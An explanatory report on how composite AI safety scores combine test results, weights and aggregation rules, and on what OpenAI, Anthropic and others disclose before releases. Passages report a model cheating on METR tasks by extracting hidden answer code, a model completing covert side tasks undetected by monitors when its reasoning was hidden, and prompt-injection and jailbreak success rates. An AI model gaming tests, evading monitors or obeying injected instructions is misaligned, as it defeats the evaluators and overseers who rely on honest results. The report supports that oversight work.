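# Disclosure of Component Scores and Weights Behind Composite AI Safety Evaluations

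## What is a composite AI safety score, and when does it affect a release?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others measure how often the model refuses requests for such help, or how often it makes things up. A composite AI safety score combines several of these results into one number, grade or level. It can summarize the results for the people who decide whether to release the model, or serve as a threshold the model must meet before release.

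An outsider who wants to check a composite score needs the results that went into it and the rule that combined them. It is hard to say whether developers and governments must disclose these, and whether they must do so before the release decision, because often there is no written rule. Large developers mostly compare their results with a separate limit for each kind of risk, and senior staff then use their judgement.

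### The parts of a composite score

An evaluation is a test of an AI model under set conditions. Its result becomes a component score, or sub-score, once it goes into a composite. A weight is a component score's share of influence on the composite. (Engineers also call the learned numbers inside an AI model "weights", but those are different.) The aggregation rule turns component scores into a composite, for example by averaging them or taking the worst result. A threshold is a level fixed in advance that triggers a safeguard, a delay or a refusal to release when a result reaches it.

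Suppose a developer gives a model three tests, each with a maximum of 100. The model scores 90 for refusing dangerous requests, 80 for honesty and 40 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training. The developer weights the tests at 50%, 30% and 20% and takes the average:

0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 77

If the developer releases any model that scores 75 or more, this one passes with its 77. It would fail if the developer used the lowest test result, 40, as the overall score. Someone who sees only the 77 cannot know that the model is easy to jailbreak, or that the developer gave the jailbreak test the least weight.

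### Capability, safety and conduct

A high score is good in that example but bad in much of AI testing, because people use the phrase "safety score" for quite different measurements.

A capability score measures what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a typical example. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. These low scores were reassuring to anyone worried about cyberattacks.

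A safety score measures how a model behaves, usually with its safeguards on, and a higher score is more reassuring. In the same card, OpenAI reports that the released version of GPT-4o refused to identify a person from a recording of their voice in 98% of the cases where it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version. Safety and capability scores can move independently, since a model may be good at hacking but nearly always refuse to do it, or be bad at hacking but always try.

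A grade of a company's conduct measures the model less directly. The best-known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Many of the indicators concern paperwork and institutions, such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and whether the company answered the Institute's own survey.

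Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Mistral came last with 0.33.

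The Index explicitly gives each of its six domains equal weight in the overall grade. Within a domain, the Institute imposed "no fixed weighting" on the indicators, so that expert reviewers could emphasize what they thought most important. If a reviewer weighted a domain's indicators equally, each Existential Safety indicator would count for about 4% of the overall grade and each Information Sharing indicator for under 2%. But reviewers did not have to do this, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers also cannot reproduce the overall score exactly from the published domain letters. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66, presumably because the letters round the underlying scores down.

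Four of the Index's Current Harms indicators are benchmarks of how safely models behave, and the Institute chose which companies to grade partly from a leaderboard of model capability. But the overall grade is for the company, so Anthropic's C+ is not a finding that a given Anthropic model is safe or unsafe to release. The grade comes out twice a year and has no formal part in the release of any particular model.

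### OpenAI's scorecard of 2023

OpenAI once had a composite that directly affected release. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first safety framework, a written policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability to act and acquire resources without human direction. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A scorecard gave each category's level before the company added safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and after.

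OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation score on the scorecard was medium or below, and would develop a model further only if that score was high or below. It applied these limits to a high or critical risk in "any of the considered categories" because capabilities do not all grow at the same speed. A rule that required high risk in all four categories would miss a model that was dangerous in only one.

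OpenAI explains how the categories combined most clearly in the GPT-4o card, which says that under the framework, the highest category determines a model's overall risk. GPT-4o was low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall level was medium, and OpenAI could release it. Averaging the four categories would have put it much nearer to low.

OpenAI derived the persuasion level in a similar way, from separate tests of text and voice against thresholds that it says it registered beforehand. Voice scored low, and text crossed "marginally" into medium on mixed evidence. Articles and chatbots from GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The model's overall level therefore depended on the text half of one category and on how OpenAI interpreted those twelve comparisons. This did not prevent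 release, because the rules allowed it at medium. If persuasion had reached high and stayed there after safeguards, the same rule would have blocked the model regardless of its levels in the other three categories.

### How a release decision runs now

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in the work. Each category now has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework no longer includes persuasion, the category that had made GPT-4o a medium risk. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness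 Framework* (2025), describes its new "Capabilities Reports" as the former scorecard, but the process no longer combines the categories into one overall level.

A release decision under this framework begins with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance to indicate that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Testers try to draw out as much capability as they can by using a version of the model that almost never refuses and pairing it with the best software tools available, since a determined attacker would look for the same advantages.

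Staff then have to interpret the results and put them into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how a reader understands them. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a way to get better performance from it.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI, which compares the evidence with the thresholds. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to provoke dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a test score above the indicative threshold does not determine the outcome by itself.

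If the model has crossed a threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, taking into account comparable models that other companies have already released. It may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose different conditions.

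However, OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and may reject the group's recommendations.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it sees a need to protect safety or intellectual property. In the announcement, OpenAI commits to publishing these findings "with each frontier model release". Leadership has already made its decision by then, so outsiders can use a system card published on that schedule only to examine the decision, not to take part in it.

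METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, offers developers a safety framework template that follows the same order as OpenAI's. Developers identify and analyse risks, decide whether to accept them, then apply safeguards and report on the model. The number of decision points has since changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before public release. It also gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

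### Weighting without written weights

This process does not require anyone to multiply results by numerical weights, but the Safety Advisory Group still weights them implicitly when it decides whether a model has reached High. Suppose a model scores above the indicative threshold on an automated biology test, expert testers are unimpressed by it, and a small laboratory study is inconclusive. If the group decides that the model has not reached High, it has given the experts more influence than the automated test. OpenAI gives the "methodological robustness" of the results as an example of what may affect the judgement. If the group discounts a test because its method is weak, it lowers that test's weight without assigning a number.

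Weighing results by judgment lets a company discount a test that turns out to be broken, which a fixed formula would keep counting at full weight. But the same freedom lets the company discount an inconvenient result, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. If the weights are explicit, critics can at least object to them and see whether they change from one model to the next. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem in its own Index, describing a tension between experts' discretion over weights and consistency across experts and domains.

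OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how much such a judgement can differ from a score. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said early test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still testing Astra and had not classified it as Critical, but it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. The pause looks cautious, and the framework lets OpenAI prepare safeguards before it makes a formal determination. But "cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's confidence, and an outsider would need to know which tests raised the doubt and how much each one counted.

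Other developers seem to work in much the same way, according to the Future of Life Institute's reading of their frameworks. The Institute recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release, and it urges the remaining four companies in the Index to publish a full safety framework. The Institute campaigns for stricter safety, so it is likely to be severe, but its recommendations would make little sense if the companies were already applying numerical formulas.

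Critics of the 2025 framework have focused on how much it leaves to judgement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety work, calls the new version's structure "clearly better" than the old one's, but objects that the passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document commits OpenAI to rather little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a harsher criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI may address some of these criticisms, since it was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

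A developer that weighs test results without a written formula can still keep a record of its decision. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A developer without a formula can therefore still disclose the component scores and why some counted for more than others, provided that somebody wrote down the reasons before the decision.

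## How much can weights and scoring rules change the verdict?

When a developer does use a formula, the choice of weights can change the verdict only for models that reach the threshold on some tests and miss it on others. A model that reaches the threshold on every test will pass under any weights, and one that misses it on every test will fail. The aggregation rule also matters for models with mixed results, sometimes more than the weights do.

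### Four aggregation rules

Suppose a model has k component scores, s₁ to sₖ, each between 0 and 100, with 100 the safest. Their weights, w₁ to wₖ, add up to 1.

The weighted arithmetic mean is the ordinary weighted average:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

A good result offsets a bad one at a fixed rate. With equal weights, an extra point in cybersecurity makes up for a point lost in biology, whether the biology score fell from 90 to 89 or from 10 to 9.

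The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ

In a geometric mean, scores offset each other proportionally. With equal weights, if one score halves, another has to double to make up for it. Losing a point therefore lowers the composite more when the score is 10 than when it is 90, and a single zero makes the composite zero.

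The minimum is simply the lowest component score:

min(s₁, s₂, … , sₖ)

If the overall score is the minimum of the test scores, good results can't offset a bad one, as with OpenAI's 2023 scorecard. Requiring each test to meet its own threshold gives the same verdict as the minimum if all the thresholds are equal. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also rates each test separately, placing it in a green, yellow or red zone.

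A capped mean is a weighted average with an emergency brake. If M is the weighted average, c the cap and t the trigger, the composite is:

min(M, c) if a critical component scores t or less; otherwise M

Above the trigger, good results offset bad ones as usual. Below it, they can raise the composite only as far as the cap.

### An invented example

A developer tests two hypothetical models for misuse in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. It releases a model if its composite score is at least 70.

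| | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 90 | 40 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 72 |

Model A is excellent at refusing to help with misuse and poor on loss of control. Model B is mediocre at everything. Their composites depend on the formula:

| Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 75 | 74 |
| Arithmetic mean, weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 66.25 | 73.5 |
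| Geometric mean, equal weights | 69.9 | 74.0 |
| Minimum | 40 | 72 |
| Equal-weight mean, capped at 60 if any score is 50 or less | 60 | 74 |

B passes every time. A wins on the first line and fails on the other four, although its test results never change.

If loss of control has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally, A's composite is 92.5 − 52.5w, which reaches the pass mark of 70 only if w is at most about 43%. B's composite is 75 − 3w, so A ranks ahead of B only if w is below about 35%. Between 35% and 43%, A passes but comes second. If every combination of the three weights were equally likely, A would pass about two times in three.

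The geometric mean is a limited safeguard because high scores can still offset a low one. A misses the threshold by less than a tenth of a point, and would pass if its biology score rose from 95 to 96. A developer that thinks a 40 on loss of control should rule out release needs a cap, a minimum or a separate threshold.

The right scoring rule depends on what the tests measure. If biology and loss of control are separate routes to a disaster, a model's refusal to help with a virus does not make it more controllable, and an average of the two scores has little meaning. If several noisy tests measure the same property, their average is better than any one of them. Under a minimum rule, one faulty test can also block a release, and each additional test makes a low score by chance more likely.

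### Scaling and double counting

Before a developer can combine a percentage with a number of hours, it has to put them on a common scale. A common method is min-max normalisation, which takes the worst and best results among the models tested and sets them to 0 and 100:

100 × (x − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

This makes every score relative to the other models in the pool. If A and B are the only two, A's scores become 100, 100 and 0, and B's become 0, 0 and 100. With equal weights, A now leads by 67 to 33, although it led by only one point on the original scores. The scaled scores no longer show that B was only 15 or 20 points behind in biology and cyber.

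*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) used this method on twelve real models. Its composite is the geometric mean of four measures: how often jailbreak prompts succeeded, how often the model gave a muddled reply, how much the jailbreak wording raised the success rate of plain harmful requests, and the gap in success between cybercrime requests and requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

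Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 because it was best in the pool on all four measures, even though jailbreak prompts worked on it 9.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0 and Llama-3.2-1B about 20. If Pal had left Qwen out, Llama would have had the highest attack success rate in the pool. Its scaled score on that measure would then have been 0, and so would its composite, because the composite is a geometric mean.

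The composite also counts one result twice. A model with a high attack success rate under jailbreaks will usually also show a large rise over plain requests, and these two measures have a correlation of 0.996 across the twelve models. The attack success rate therefore has about half of the effective weight, although its stated weight is a quarter. Pal points out the double counting and presents the composite as descriptive only.

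Double counting can change a verdict on its own. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds a second biology test that gives the same results as the first, and weights all four tests equally. Model A's arithmetic mean rises from 75 to 80. Its geometric mean rises from 69.9 to 75.5, so A, which had failed, now passes and scores higher than B. This happens because the extra test cuts the weight of loss of control from a third to a quarter, even though the formula is the same and the test reveals nothing new about the model. A developer can avoid this by splitting one test's weight between the two biology tests.

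### Average against worst case

A public dashboard shows how much the choice of rule matters with real models. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritizes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewrote each one in several ways meant to keep the harmful request intact, and also placed it in a realistic work scenario.

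Readers can switch between two summaries of the same responses. The average view includes all of a model's responses to the rewritten items and scenarios. The worst-case view takes the model's lowest score on each item and averages those scores. Every model scores 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view.

The order of the models changes only a little. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 come first and second on both views, while GPT-5.6 Sol drops just below GPT-oss-120b. But the scores themselves change a great deal, which affects whether a model meets a threshold. The dashboard has no pass mark, but with the 70 from the invented example, 13 of the 18 models would pass on the average view and only two on the worst-case view. Llama 3.1 8B falls the most, from 72.4 to 35.8.

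The worst-case figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The lowest of several scores will be below their average even if the scores differ only by chance. Some rewrites also changed the request. A human rater found that 83% of a sample preserved the original harm, but only 67% did so for manipulation. If a rewrite makes a request harder to score fairly, the worst-case rule is likely to select the response to that rewrite. For misuse, though, the average probably understates the danger, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work.

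The worst-case view still averages across benchmarks, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. In that view, Google's models score 97.2 on direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm and 24.6 on requests specific enough to be useful in practice. The dashboard averages these to 60.9 and gives a B−.

The number of benchmarks in each category also creates weights that are easy to overlook. Each of the four risks counts for a quarter of the overall score, so the only graded benchmark for loss of control has 25% of the weight, while each of the eleven for manipulation has about 2%. The dashboard also labels some benchmarks "diagnostic" and leaves them out of the grade, which gives them a weight of zero. One of them measures hazardous knowledge, and every company would get an F or F− on it.

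### How much should capability count?

The dashboard also has a slider that lets readers decide how much a model's capability should count against it. If s is the safety score and c is the model's capability score, the overall score is:

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The score depends only on the model's behaviour at w = 0 and only on its capability at w = 1. In the second case, the weakest model scores best however it behaves.

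There is an argument for an intermediate weight, because a capable model can do more damage if its safeguards fail. But changing w can reverse a ranking. If one hypothetical model scores 90 on safety and 50 on capability, and another scores 70 and 20, the first leads until w passes 0.35. At w = 0.5, the second leads by 75 to 67. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell whether the second model refused harmful requests or was too weak to do much with them.

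### What a cap does

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap so that high scores elsewhere can't mask one severe failure. It scores AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. It combines ten component scores into a Composite Trust Score, with weights from 6% to 15%. Security has a weight of only 8%, so under a plain weighted average an agent could score 0 for security and still get 92 overall.

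The cap brings that agent down to 30. It applies when an agent scores 29.9 or lower on security, on reporting its tools' output faithfully, or on keeping to the expected course of action. An agent with 30 on security and 100 on everything else gets a composite score of 94.4. Lowering its security score to 29.9 would trigger the cap and reduce the composite by more than 64 points.

GPT-5 averaged 95 on seven of the nine tasks tested, but its scores on the other two, an email task with hidden malicious instructions and a jailbreak, were capped at 30. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 across all nine, so the two capped tasks explain almost the entire gap between its score and GPT-5's overall 80.6. The results table gives only the capped scores for those tasks, so readers can't work out how GPT-5 would have done without the cap.

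The same 30 also covers two different failures. AgentAudit classed GPT-5's response to the jailbreak as knowing compliance with a malicious instruction, and its response to the email as a failure to understand the task. Each task was run only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every model, including itself, so these results are better evidence about the formula than about which model is safer.

The cap depends on another set of weights. AgentAudit's security score is a weighted average across six kinds of attack, with jailbreaks making up 20%. An agent that fell for every jailbreak but resisted all other attacks would score 80 for security, far from triggering the cap. With perfect scores elsewhere, its composite would be 98.4. Nag and colleagues describe both sets of weights as defaults that need empirical calibration.

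### Scoring rules underneath the weights

Evaluators have to decide what counts as success on a test before they can weight its score. METR (2026) had difficulty with this decision when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of coding tasks at over 100.

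Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
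| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. It would have been far ahead of both under the most generous rule.

One reason to count Sol's cheating attempts as failures is that it did not solve those tasks as METR intended. But it might have been able to solve some of them honestly, so the resulting 11.3 hours may be too low. Discarding the attempts avoids counting them either way, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which would make the result depend partly on the tester.

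METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged from other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. No choice of weights would have reconciled the figures of 11 and 270 hours.

### When the tests change

A model's composite score can also change because the publisher has replaced some of the tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines ten capability evaluations into its Intelligence Index. On 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quoted the company's score of 61 for OpenAI's new model, Astra, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol.

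In between, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3 of the index, which replaced a coding test (10% of the index) with a harder edition and a banking test (5%) with a broader test of office work. The four category weights stayed the same. Astra did well on both new tests, scoring 59.1% on the coding test against Sol's 39.9%, so it gained on its rivals even though its own index score fell.

The published weights show that this explanation is incomplete. Even if Astra had scored 100% on both of the old tests, the swap could not have lowered its index by as much as six points. The index fell by eight, so something else must have changed too. The verdict Willison quoted has no version number, so it may come from an edition before 4.2, which made other changes.

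A new version of this index can also change other composites that use it. Emmerson and colleagues take their capability score from version 4.3. With their slider at w = 0.5, GPT-5.6 Sol's average safety score of 83.7 and capability score of 47 give it an overall score of about 67. With the earlier capability score of 61, its overall score would have been 57. Sol would appear ten points safer because another organisation had made its tests harder.

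### Testing how sensitive a verdict is

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a composite under different assumptions to see whether the verdict changes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, recommend one for their own benchmark, which measures whether robots stay within their permissions, recover safely from failures and accept human control. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated any of the composite's 22 weights against evidence. They suggest ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights (equal, heavier on capability controls, and heavier on accountability) and flagging any pair that changes places. They argue that the choice of weights hardly matters if the order stays the same, but that a change in order is important information about the ranking.

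Trying three sets of weights can still miss the point where a verdict flips. For a weighted average, it is better to calculate that point directly, as with the 43% for model A. A developer could report that A passes unless loss of control counts for more than 43% of the score, and readers could then decide whether it should. Readers could also do the calculation themselves from the component scores and the threshold, without knowing the developer's weights. They would find that changing the weights doesn't change the verdict for model B.

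Changing the weights also leaves the aggregation rule untested. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a kitchen robot looking for a mug opens a cabinet without the permission it needs. It scores 0.75, 0 and 1 on three measures of whether it respected its limits. The equal-weight average of these scores is 0.58, while the minimum is 0. One of the benchmark's own principles is that such events should count as penalties rather than disappear into an average, but all three recommended sets of weights would average them. A full analysis would also vary the scaling, the list of tests and the treatment of disputed results such as Sol's cheating.

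It is less certain whether ordinary readers can use this information. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored the dashboard. Of these, 17 said they could tell the average view from the worst-case view, 14 said they understood how the capability weights were determined, and only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent. The researchers used a small convenience sample and asked people whether they understood without testing them.

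### Can outsiders work out secret weights?

A developer that publishes its component scores and composites may reveal its weights by accident. If the composite is an exact weighted average of k components, outsiders need to find only k − 1 weights, because the weights sum to 100%. Each release gives them one equation, so k − 1 suitable releases are enough to solve for all the weights.

In the invented example there are three components, so two releases are enough. Suppose the developer publishes the component scores in the table and composites of 66.25 for A and 73.5 for B. Model B scored 75 on both misuse tests and 72 on loss of control, so its composite is 75 − 3w₃. For this to equal 73.5, w₃ must be 0.5. The other two weights therefore add up to 0.5, and A's composite gives:

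95w₁ + 90(0.5 − w₁) + 40 × 0.5 = 66.25

This simplifies to 65 + 5w₁ = 66.25, so w₁ is 0.25 and w₂ is also 0.25.

Outsiders can find the weights this way only if the equations from the releases, together with the one that makes the weights add up to 1, are linearly independent. If a second model scored exactly ten points lower than the first on every test, its composite would be ten points lower under any weights, and outsiders would learn nothing more about the weights. The same method works for a weighted geometric mean if every score is above zero, because taking logarithms turns it into a weighted average. It doesn't work for a composite that takes the minimum score, because a minimum has no weights.

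Extra releases provide a check on the answer. The dashboard publishes four category scores and an overall score for each of nine companies, which is more than enough to test a guess at the weights. Equal weights of 25% reproduce all nine overall scores to within rounding.

However, rounding can leave some weights very uncertain when there are only a few releases. If the developer in the invented example rounds its composites to 66 and 74, the weight for loss of control could be anywhere from 47% to 50%, a fairly narrow range. But the weight for biology could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and the weight for cyber from 20% to 53%. These ranges are wide because A and B each score about the same in biology as in cyber, so moving weight between those two tests barely changes their composites. Letter grades, like those in the Future of Life Institute's index, lose far more information than whole numbers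 do.

A hidden component is a worse obstacle, because every new release adds another unknown score. Suppose the developer weights the three published tests equally, at about 26.7% each, and gives the remaining 20% to a secret test. If A scored 31.25 on the secret test and B scored 71.5, their composites would again be 66.25 and 73.5. An outsider who assumed there were only three tests would wrongly conclude that loss of control made up half the score.

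The method also assumes that the developer keeps the same weights from one release to the next. It doesn't work when a committee judges case by case.

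## What do developers disclose now?

Anthropic publishes many component scores with each model and usually explains its safety verdicts in words instead of combining the results by a formula. It does combine many tests into one index, which it uses as evidence of whether a model could speed up AI research. Other large developers' promises range from publishing their reasons for a release to publishing little more than the list of capabilities they track.

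### Test results for Anthropic's latest models

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) briefly summarizes each model's system card and refers readers to the card for the complete public results. Many readers will stop at the summary because the cards are very long. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi calls them "giant doorstops" and describes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 as "stingy" by comparison.

Some figures in the summaries are composites. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases, down from 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also gives separate rates for coding (0.2%), using software tools (4.0%), and operating a computer through its screen (24.4%).

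A plain average of those three rates would be 9.5%, so they can't have equal weight in the overall rate of 7.1%. If the overall rate is a weighted average of these three alone, computer use has a weight of between 15% and 29%, depending on how the rest is split between coding and tool use. The weights may reflect the number of tests of each kind, but Anthropic doesn't state the weights in the summary. For a company that wants the model to operate computers, the more relevant rate is 24.4%, which is more than three times the overall rate.

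Anthropic's chart for this benchmark also includes models from other developers. Three of these models (Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3) did not take the computer-use tests, so their overall rates leave out the category in which Haiku 5.5 did worst. Without that category, Haiku 5.5 would score between 0.2% and 4.0%. Anthropic mentions the omission and gives the separate rates, so readers can roughly correct for it.

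The score on a single test can also depend on weights. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. The model gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. Anthropic says it did better overall, "weighing right answers against wrong ones". This result depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the summary omits. If a new model gave 30 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones than the old model, it would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than three times the credit for a right one.

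Elsewhere, Anthropic reports results separately. It tested how Sonnet 5.5 handles political subjects with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. Without added instructions, the model scored 97.9% for answering both sides equally well, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. It acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time, down from 45.7%. An average of the two measures would have risen, hiding this decline.

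### How Anthropic explains its verdicts

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests models for catastrophic risks before release. Its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, contains four main judgements:

| Risk | Verdict | Score given | Mark given | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | 55.8% on an internal engineering test | 85% | Low score; no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress; METR's findings agree |
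| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as over the threshold | None | None | As capable as earlier models that Anthropic treated this way |
| Novel weapons | Below the threshold | None | None | Experts found the same weaknesses as in Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Unintended behaviour | Low risk | None | None | No rise since August 2026; monitors that could read the model's reasoning almost always caught hidden tasks |

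Only the first judgement comes with a score and a reference point. For the others, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it found and what mattered most.

Anthropic gave expert opinion more weight than test scores when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons. It reports that the model made modest gains over earlier models on automated tests, but that experts who probed it found its new ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human expertise. It does not say how large the test gains would have had to be to change that conclusion.

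Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold for known weapons, but as a precaution it treats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as if they had and adds safeguards. It also restricts some biology research on Opus 5.5, although it judges the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons. A reader who saw only the verdicts on the two thresholds would underestimate these precautions.

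The summary for Opus 5.5 leaves out a less reassuring result from Anthropic's tests of whether the model could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. The summary reports that Opus 5.5 almost always failed when the monitor could read its reasoning. The summary for Haiku 5.5 adds that when the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test, compared with 6% for Haiku. Anthropic explains that its monitors do read the reasoning in practice. That is a sensible reason to give the first result more weight, but readers of the Opus summary aren't told the second.

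Anthropic also settles many questions by comparing a model with an earlier one. It says that Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests", and since Opus 5.5 is below the higher thresholds, it concludes that Sonnet 5.5 is too. The full cards contain similar arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

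Counting the tests on which a model does worse is an informal aggregation rule. It weights every test equally, regardless of how large the difference is or how dangerous the skill is. A model that did worse on nine tests and better on one could still pose the greater risk if that one test measured the skill that attackers lack.

Anthropic explained one such exception for Haiku 5.5. On one part of one test, the model predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are stronger overall. Anthropic kept its verdict that Haiku was below the threshold for novel weapons because the model struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and had trouble with longer research tasks. The explanation gives no numerical weights, but an expert could still dispute it. However, Anthropic had tested Haiku's abilities in this area only with automated tests,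 because the model was not at the frontier, so there were no expert findings to check the results against.

The overall risk level can also change for reasons other than a model's test scores. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The summaries give no rule for how much uncertainty should change the level.

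Anthropic publishes its system cards at about the same time as it releases the models. The Opus 5 card is dated July 24, 2026, and Anthropic lists the model's release as July, so outsiders could have had the card for at most a week before the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and both models came out that month. Cards can also change after publication. Six days after the date on the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that can use more of them may do better on a test.

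### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

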